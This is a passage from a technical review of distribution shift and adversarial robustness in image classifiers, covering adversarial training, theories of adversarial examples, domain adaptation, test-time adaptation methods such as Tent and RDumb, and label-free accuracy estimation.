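The clearest evidence comes from ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes each object onto a background from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The background gap, which is the difference in accuracy between these two versions, was larger than the ordinary network's for nine of the ten ℓ2 models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

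On Waterbirds, only the last layer of each network was retrained. The accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger than in the ordinary network for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. These results fit the theory for ℓ2 but show no consistent effect for ℓ∞. With a wider ResNet, some ℓ∞ models had smaller gaps than the ordinary network, which the theory doesn't explain.

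Two other datasets mark which part of each picture contains the object, so Moayeri and colleagues could add noise to the object or the background and compare the effects. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks relatively more sensitive to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training did. They conjecture that backgrounds differ less between 1,000 fine-grained classes than between ten broad ones, which would make the spurious features smaller in scale and so less useful against an ℓ∞ attacker.

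The fifth dataset, ObjectNet, is the only one here with a natural shift in the usual sense, and it provides the weakest support. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet and found that the ratio fell under adversarial training. The equivalent ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant, which they attribute to corruptions leaving the link between objects and backgrounds intact.

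But less accurate networks tend to have lower ratios even without adversarial training. On ImageNetV2, AlexNet kept 78% of its ImageNet accuracy, while the best model kept 87%. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget scored only 56.1% on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, so its lower accuracy, rather than ObjectNet's backgrounds, could explain a low ratio on ObjectNet. Comparing it with normally trained models of equal accuracy would be fairer. The ImageNet-C figures also leave out the weather corruptions, including fog, where adversarial training had done the most harm.

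Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images so that a reddish or greenish cast predicted which half of the classes an image belonged to. Normally trained networks were more accurate under attack when this correlation was stronger, as long as the test images had it too. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of the brightness range, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget, so an attacker limited to that budget could not remove it. A spurious feature can therefore make a network harder to attack and also more likely to fail when the lighting changes.

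### When the trade-off reverses

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find conditions under which an ℓ∞ attack in training makes a classifier less dependent on spurious features. In their model, a core feature always agrees with the label, and a spurious one agrees with it for a share ζ of the training examples. Each feature forms two Gaussian clusters with means μ and −μ, and its separability is

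m = μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ

which is larger when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread. Because the attack in adversarial training changes at every step, they analyse a simpler procedure. They fit a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the training examples once, fit a second classifier on the result, and test both on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

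When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, training on data with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy, as Moayeri and colleagues would predict. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate, and also when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Training with ℓ2 perturbations produced no reliable gain.

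A small example shows part of the reason. Let the core feature's clusters be centred at ±2 and the spurious feature's at ±0.5, with the same spread. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 moves the core feature 5% of the way to zero but the spurious feature 20% of the way, so the spurious feature loses more of its value as a predictor. This agrees with the scale condition in the earlier theorem. Wang and colleagues add a second condition, the strength of the correlation.

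They confirmed the pattern with standard adversarial training, but only for linear classifiers on synthetic data with two features. They also point out that separability is hard to measure in real data. A developer therefore can't yet use these conditions to predict whether adversarial training will help on, say, X-rays from a new hospital.

### Whether resistance to attack survives a shift

The converse question is whether a network that resists attacks on familiar images also resists them on unfamiliar ones. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on several domains and attacked them on a domain absent from training. Some of the robustness carried over, and the amount was largely unrelated to how similar the domains looked.

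*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and 6 kinds of attack the models had not been trained against. Robustness dropped severely, but a model's robustness on familiar data predicted its robustness on shifted data. The relationship was roughly linear, much as it is for accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues infer from this that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shift, however much they improve on familiar data.

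The two findings are compatible, since a network can keep part of its resistance to attack and still lose a lot. Some loss is also unavoidable, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. If accuracy on clean images falls from 85% to 60%, accuracy under attack can't be above 60%.

### Methods meant to improve both

Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced AdvProp in 2020 to train networks on clean and adversarial images together. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale a layer's values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Because adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, AdvProp gives them separate normalization layers. After training, it uses only the layers for clean images. An AdvProp model reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, the highest in Taori and colleagues' testbed for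 a model without extra training data. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points.

AdvProp's separate layers may not be essential, since Kireev and colleagues report similar results on corruptions from plain adversarial training with a well-chosen budget. AdvProp is also meant mainly to improve accuracy, and its score on renditions is not evidence that the network would withstand a strong attack.

Milder attacks during training seem to help more generally. *Generalist++* (2025) compares several forms of adversarial training on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. With the larger of two networks, standard adversarial training reached 42.1% accuracy, training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images reached 46.4%, and "friendly" adversarial training, which stops each attack soon after it succeeds, reached 47.6%. Kireev and colleagues instead limited how far an attack may move a network's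 internal responses, which track visible differences better than pixel values do, and found that this added to the gains from AugMix and DeepAugment.

Most of these networks are ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) extends the positive claims to audio. Neither this study nor the image experiments show how adversarial training would affect a large model pretrained on web data, which starts with a much broader range of features.

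A more direct approach is to train against natural changes, such as snow or haze, instead of an attacker's small pixel changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes first training a model of natural variation, which can add such changes to a clear photograph, and then training the classifier against the variations it handles worst. On photographs of street signs with graded levels of snow, rain and haze, classifiers trained this way did comparatively well under the worst conditions. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, the method requires the developer to know which variation to expect and to have examples of it.

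## Do adversarial examples and shift failures have the same cause?

Adversarial training improves accuracy under some shifts and reduces it under others. This suggests that adversarial examples and shift failures don't have exactly the same cause, though they may share one for certain shifts. The explanations researchers have proposed for adversarial examples differ in which shift failures they would also explain.

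### Errors in noise imply errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that we should expect adversarial examples in any network that makes mistakes on noisy images. Accuracy in noise depends on how often noisy images fall in the network's error set, which contains every input it gets wrong, and adversarial robustness depends on how close that set comes to the original image.

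For a linear classifier, one determines the other. Suppose an image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and every point beyond the boundary is an error. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The error rate is therefore

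μ = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√n. In three dimensions that is 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy point. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the typical length is 5.54. A 1% error rate under this noise then implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image.

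Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the linear prediction, though the match can be rough for a single image. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", and the formula therefore predicts an error with that label at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

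Their second result holds for a boundary of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noisy copies of an image have an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this maximum. If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. Raising the median distance to 0.5 at the same noise level would require an error rate of at most Φ(−5), or about one in 3.5 million.

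All five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved noisy images further from errors mainly by reducing the error rate in noise. But the inequality applies only to noisy images, so a network can in principle resist attacks on clean images without improving in noise, as an adversarially trained MNIST network did.

### Why the argument stops at noise

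If errors in noise and adversarial examples are linked, a method that reduces one should reduce the other. Adversarial training and noise training each reduced both. Several published defences that later proved ineffective had not improved accuracy in noise either, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences in noise, which takes little computation.

The connection is much weaker for other corruptions, such as fog and contrast changes, on which adversarial training lowers accuracy. Even robustness to noise can be narrow. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on images with the heaviest Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate when the same kind of noisy image was saved as a JPEG.

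The derivation depends on noise that spreads evenly over thousands of directions. If such noise often lands in an error region, that region must come close to the original image. Switching to a new hospital or background changes many pixels together, by a large amount and probably along far fewer directions. The new images may be far from the old ones, and neither the formula nor the inequality then lets us infer an error near the old images from a high error rate on the new ones.

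### Predictive features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

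It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst change δ within the attacker's budget:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. ERM does not penalize such features, because they lower the training loss as well as any others.

Suppose dog pictures contain a fixed pattern that makes half of the 3,072 pixel values 0.01 brighter and the other half 0.01 darker. Cat pictures contain the reverse pattern, and every value also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Nobody could see the pattern, but a classifier that compares the average brightness of the two halves would be right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can reverse the pattern.

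To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take an image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network answers "cat".
3. Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on such images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

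| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on an ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing that works on ordinary images. The last row is especially striking because every dog in that training set might be labeled "cat", so a network that learned what dogs look like to us would call real dogs cats.

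In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with substantial accuracy under attack, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The hypothesis also explains why an attack made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same fragile features. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were indeed easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

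### Replies to the relabelling experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of published replies. One concern was that an adversarial change towards "cat" might add faint traces of ordinary cat features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy when the target classes were random. This weakens the evidence in the middle row of the table but not in the last row, where robust features lead to the wrong answer.

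In a separate reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh pointed out that a feature can count as useful and non-robust even if its fragile part predicts nothing. Adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile, useless one can produce such a feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but argue that networks trained on the relabelled images could not have used such features to classify normal images.

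In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that come from flaws in one classifier rather than from any property of the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist. The relabelling experiment therefore shows that predictive but fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only cause.

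These features may also be less foreign to people than they sound. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give an adversarial image. For most of the images, they were right much more often than chance.

### Fragile features and spurious features

Fragile and spurious features both predict the label in training, but a fragile feature fails when someone alters it slightly, while a spurious feature fails when its relation to the label changes. In the invented example, brightening the whole picture does not change the comparison between the two halves of the pattern. Doubling the variance of the random variation lowers accuracy only from 99.7% to 97.5%. Blur might erase the pattern, but many natural shifts would not.

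The two properties can occur in any combination:

| | Still predicts the label in the new setting | No longer predicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| A small attack cannot reverse it | Body of a car | Highway behind the car |
| A small attack can reverse it | Faint texture typical of an animal's fur | Faint trace of one hospital's scanner |

Only reliance on something like the scanner trace causes both adversarial and shift failures. Reliance on the highway can even help against an attacker. In Moayeri and colleagues' tinted images, a spurious correlation that also held in the test data raised accuracy under attack.

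The fragile-feature hypothesis could therefore explain some failures after a change of scanner, camera or image compression, but it is a poor explanation for failures on new backgrounds. It is still unknown how many fragile features survive a typical natural shift, because Ilyas and colleagues tested the networks they trained on relabelled images on the standard test images. Testing those networks on CIFAR-10.1 or on images from a new hospital would measure this directly.

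### Errors near the true boundary and errors everywhere

Another hypothesis is that adversarial changes push an image off the data manifold, the set of realistic images, into regions where training has not determined the network's answers. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs are still realistic. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem by using a task where the network must say whether a computer-drawn curve crosses itself.

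A program draws each curve from a list of 1,200 numbers and computes the correct label. Kindermans and Staats could therefore estimate how difficult a drawing is from how small a change to its numbers would change the correct label. They trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million drawings, and it reached 98.75% accuracy. About 53% of its test errors were on drawings within the smallest distance they measured from the true class boundary, where curves nearly touch or barely cross, compared with 6% of ordinary drawings.

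They then attacked the network in two ways. One attack made a very hard-to-see change to the pixels, with an ℓ2 norm of 0.15. The other changed the list of numbers, so the result was always a possible drawing, and they recomputed the correct label each time.

| Network and attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training, pixels changed | 12.86% |
| Ordinary training, curve changed (most effective size) | 94.8% |
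| Training with noise, pixels changed | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to possible drawings removed more than 90% of the errors, and the remaining errors tended to be on harder curves. The pixel attack succeeded on almost every curve, including those with large, obvious loops. Noise training worked because it taught the network how to answer for inputs near each drawing, which also fits Ford and colleagues' account.

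In the same study, Kindermans and Staats generated curves with two formulas, and networks trained on curves from one formula were at least 97.6% accurate on curves from the other. A network can therefore handle a moderate shift well and still fail under a tiny attack, which is hard to explain if shift failures and adversarial examples have a single cause.

Kindermans and Staats note that noise training protects much less on photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also protected less on larger drawings, with an accuracy of 88.5% when the resolution was doubled and the attack scaled to match. They also had unlimited data and exact labels, which ImageNet lacks. Networks misclassify many clear, unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A, so errors on realistic images are not always borderline cases. Leaving the manifold may help explain failures under artificial noise, but a car on grass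 is realistic, and the network must have learned the right feature to recognise it.

### More features than dimensions

A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to how networks store information. A layer with d dimensions can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has activation aᵢ and direction vᵢ of length one, reading out feature j gives

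aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can raise each activation by 0.1. Raising the target's own activation adds 0.1 to the readout, and raising the other 50 adds 0.5.

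Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a toy task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct class has the most. They could recompute the correct class after every attack, so they counted only real mistakes. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, the classes' representations overlapped, and attacks closely followed the direction predicted from those overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. When every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when the training data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and in 5% when it left the arrangement free.

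The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and compared each attack's effect on the classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. The network with the two-dimensional layer was only 58.7% accurate on clean images, compared with 89.3% for the other, so the strongest result comes from an unusually constrained network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the formula for the best attack does not by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

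Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks, increasing superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But vulnerability dipped when networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition.

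Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations using a few features at a time, on ResNet-18 models. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained models, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may also simplify activations in other ways, so this is weak evidence that superposition is the main cause.

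They also offer another interpretation of the relabelling experiment, in which the adversarial changes carry information about useful features through interference. The fragility would then come from how the network stores a feature rather than from the feature itself. This interpretation is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' accuracy figures, but it suggests a different remedy, because a network could store the same feature with less overlap.

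Neither superposition study tested natural shifts. Interference between features could contribute to failures when a new setting activates them in unfamiliar combinations. But a car detector that relies on asphalt would still fail on cars on grass even if every feature had its own dimension.

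## Using unlabelled data from the new setting

Most of the methods described so far prepare a model for a shift before anyone has seen data from the new setting. Once the model is in use, unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful. A hospital with a new scanner has thousands of images from it well before doctors confirm the diagnoses. Such data can help improve the model or predict its accuracy there.

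### A bound on the error in the new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source S, will work on another, the target T. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on many people's email and then given to a new user. For every classifier h in a class H, such as all linear classifiers, they prove that

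ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) measures the difference between source and target inputs that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. It is small if the new user and the old ones mostly agree on what counts as spam. The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating d from a limited sample.

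A developer can estimate the divergence without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of each, ½d is roughly 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. With a source error of 5% and a λ of 3%, the target error is then at most 28%. If the second classifier misclassifies only 10% of each, the bound rises to 88%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Unlabelled data provide no information about λ.

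### Why matching features can fail

The bound motivates training a network to produce features that look alike in both settings, which makes d small. Adversarial domain adaptation does this with labelled source images and unlabelled target images. A second network is trained to predict from the features which setting an image came from, while the main network is trained to make those predictions wrong. "Adversarial" refers to these opposing goals, and no attacker is involved.

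Suppose half of the source images show dogs and half show cats, but 90% of the target images show dogs. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both settings, any classifier that uses them labels the same fraction of images "dog" in both. A classifier that makes no errors on the source labels 50% of target images "dog", so it mislabels at least 40% of the target images. The source error and the divergence are both zero, but the bound still holds because matching the features has raised λ to at least 0.4. A developer without target labels would not notice this increase.

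### Reweighting for covariate shift and label shift

If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the average loss on the target equals a weighted average on the source:

Σₓ Q(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(x)

Importance weighting weights each training example by Q(x)/P(x), where Q(x) is the input's probability density in the new setting and P(x) is its density in the old one. This ratio is usually unknown, but a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones can estimate it. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 90% probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

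But weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training photographs were taken at night, but 90% of the new ones are. Each night photograph gets a weight of 90 and each daytime one a weight of about 0.1. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 12, so the 1,000 weighted photographs provide about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. If the training set has no night photographs, weighting can't help.

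For label shift, Lipton and colleagues' confusion-matrix method gives the new class frequencies. We then correct the model's probabilities by multiplying each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the earlier medical example, a positive test meant a 50% chance of illness when 10% of people were ill. When 1% are ill, the weight for "ill" becomes 0.5 × 0.01/0.10 = 0.05 and the weight for "healthy" becomes 0.5 × 0.99/0.90 = 0.55, so the chance of illness is 0.05/0.60, or about 8%.

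The correction is less reliable when the classifier is less accurate. If the classifier labels 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people as positive, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of positives moves the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. If the two rates are 55% and 45%, the same error moves it by 10 points.

### Updating a model while it is in use

Domain adaptation needs target data before training ends. According to *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), the resulting model works only on the target it was prepared for. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model as new inputs arrive.

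The simplest version changes only the batch normalization layers. In each channel, such a layer computes

x′ = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's values, and γ and β are learned numbers. A deployed network normally uses the μ and σ saved from training. Suppose they are 10 and 4 for some channel, but fog changes the real values to 6 and 2. An activation of 8 is then unusually high for a foggy image, but the saved statistics turn it into −0.5, which looks low. Recomputing μ and σ on a batch of foggy images turns it into +1. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) combines the new statistics with the saved ones, treating the saved ones as a prior.

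Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Their objective is the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when the network is confident. For two classes, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. For each batch, Tent does the following:

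1. Recompute μ and σ in every normalization layer.
2. Predict the labels.
3. Change γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
4. Use the changed values for the next batch.

The idea relies on confident predictions being right more often, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted images.

Test-time training uses a different objective and has to begin before deployment. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) trains a network on the main task together with a second task whose labels can be generated automatically, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. When a new image arrives, the network trains on the second task with that image, which changes the layers the two tasks share, and then predicts the label. This works with a single image, but an online version keeps the changes from one image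 to the next, assuming that the shift stays the same or changes smoothly.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10-C:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% |
| Adversarial domain adaptation | 18.3% |
| Test-time training | 17.5% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 17.3% |
| Tent | 14.3% |

Recomputing the statistics accounts for most of the gain. On ImageNet-C, it gave an error of 49.9%, about the same as the 50.2% from Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training. Tent's error was 44.0%.

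Tent can increase error on harder shifts. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on photographed house numbers. Tent raised it to 79.8%, while a domain adaptation method that trained on both datasets together lowered it to 38.7%. Tent makes the network more confident in its answers, which reinforces its mistakes when most of those answers are wrong.

### Small batches and streams sorted by class

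These gains come from large, shuffled batches. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) found that on satellite images, the accuracy of methods that rely on batch statistics fell almost to that of random guessing at the smallest batch sizes, because a mean computed from one or two images is mostly noise.

Real inputs also tend to arrive in runs of the same class. A wildlife camera may photograph the same herd for an hour. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 for deer and 1 for foxes. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 2, and subtracting it makes deer positive and foxes negative. In a batch of only deer the mean is 3, and subtracting it removes the signal that identifies them. In *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025), the accuracy of DeYO, an entropy-based method, fell below 20% on CIFAR-100-C when the classes arrived in strongly correlated order.

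*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) finds that batch normalization is a major obstacle to stable adaptation. Networks whose normalization doesn't depend on the batch, including most vision transformers, were more stable but still failed in many cases. The paper's remedy, SAR, ignores some of the noisy images that would cause the largest updates.

### Collapse over long runs

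Adaptation can also fail slowly. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a test of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. They chose the severities so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would find every stage about equally hard. The table compares accuracy on this test with accuracy on an older one, a tenth as long, that joins the most severe versions of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end:

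| ResNet-50 | Shorter test | Long test, easy | Long test, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain images and images whose predictions resemble earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and CoTTA resets 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. ETA and CoTTA look safe on the shorter test, but on the long one CoTTA's accuracy ends up well below the unadapted network's, and ETA nearly stops working at medium difficulty.

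Entropy falls whenever the network becomes more confident, whether or not it is right, and a network that gives every image the same confident answer has almost zero entropy. Once a few errors have changed the weights, later updates can compound those errors. Recomputing the statistics avoids this accumulation because it starts afresh with each batch.

RDumb uses ETA's objective and resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting alone raises accuracy at medium difficulty from 1.1% to 38.9%, slightly above EATA. With a vision transformer, EATA fell below the unadapted network (38.5% against 42.0%), while RDumb reached 50.2%. RDumb and EATA were about equal on some stronger networks, so resetting is competitive with the elaborate methods but does not always beat them.

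Resetting also has drawbacks. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. Choosing the interval, or any other setting, is difficult without labels. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) tuned existing methods using only information that a developer would have. Only one method did well however they tuned it, and it resets the model at every step. Tuning worked consistently only when it used a few labelled test images or the pretraining data.

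### Adapting image-text models

CLIP's category texts give adaptation methods more to adjust. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP*, tested more than 20 methods in one codebase. The table includes the best method in each column. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and the specialised tasks include recognising aircraft, flowers and land use:

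| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Specialised tasks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| TPT | The text prompt, for each image | 59.9% | 65.0% | 25.6% |
| TPS | The representation of each category's text | 63.0% | 65.2% | 27.4% |
| OnZeta | A running record of earlier predictions | 59.9% | 69.4% | 29.4% |
| ZERO | Nothing; altered copies of the image vote | 60.9% | 64.1% | 23.0% |
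| DeYO | Normalization layers | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |

Adjusting the normalization layers helps a lot with corrupted images, where brightness and fine detail have changed, but hardly at all with drawings or unusual photographs. A developer therefore needs to know roughly what kind of shift to expect before choosing a method.

Huang and colleagues also let TPT keep its changes from one image to the next instead of resetting after each one. Accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%, so collapse is not limited to older networks. Sorting the stream by class hurt CLIP less than it hurt earlier classifiers. Most methods gained nothing from the sorting, but two designed to exploit it did better when the stream was more strongly sorted.

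Progress among these methods has been slow. *The Illusion of Progress* (Sheng, Liang et al., 2025) compared 15 of them under equal conditions. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, average accuracy on the four natural shifts was 40.7% without adaptation, 43.8% with TPT (2022), and 44.9% with the best later method. Adaptation also made the model overconfident. Averaged over those four test sets and ImageNet, TPT raised the calibration error from 6.1% to 16.4%, and the method that did best on specialised tasks raised it to 53.0%. Adapting the model could therefore leave someone worse off if they use its confidence to decide which cases need a human check.

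The same study tested whether adaptation protects against attacks. Under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, accuracy was 1.8% for a vision-transformer version of CLIP, 1.9% for TPT and 37.7% for ZERO. But Sheng and colleagues made the adversarial images using plain CLIP, so an attacker who targeted ZERO's voting procedure might lower its accuracy much further.

Adaptation also worked poorly with adversarial training. For a CLIP model fine-tuned on attacks of size 1/255, five of the six methods that adapt to one image at a time lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Most methods that learn from a stream of images raised it, but an attacker can add images to the stream. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, five of eight methods lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on the clean images, probably because they had stored features of the attacked ones. On satellite images,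 one method's accuracy fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. An attack on a fixed model affects only the altered image, but an attack on a model that learns from a stream can also reduce accuracy on other people's images.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A developer may prefer to leave the model alone and find out whether it still works. Average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues, takes two steps:

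1. On labelled source data, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of examples below it equals the model's error rate.
2. On the target data, take the share of examples below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 source images, and its confidence is below 70% on exactly 100 of the 1,000, though not necessarily the same ones. The method then sets the threshold at 70%. If 2,500 of 10,000 target images fall below it, the estimated error is 25%. Some threshold always gives the right error on the target, but it may not be the one chosen on the source. For example, a car detector that relies on asphalt may be very confident that a car on grass is not a car, and the method would count that answer as correct.

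*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek and colleagues, 2022) uses several models instead. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so agreement can be measured without labels. Where accuracy is on the line, plotting the agreement of pairs of neural networks on shifted data against their agreement on familiar data also gives a line. This line has the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line (*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, 2024).

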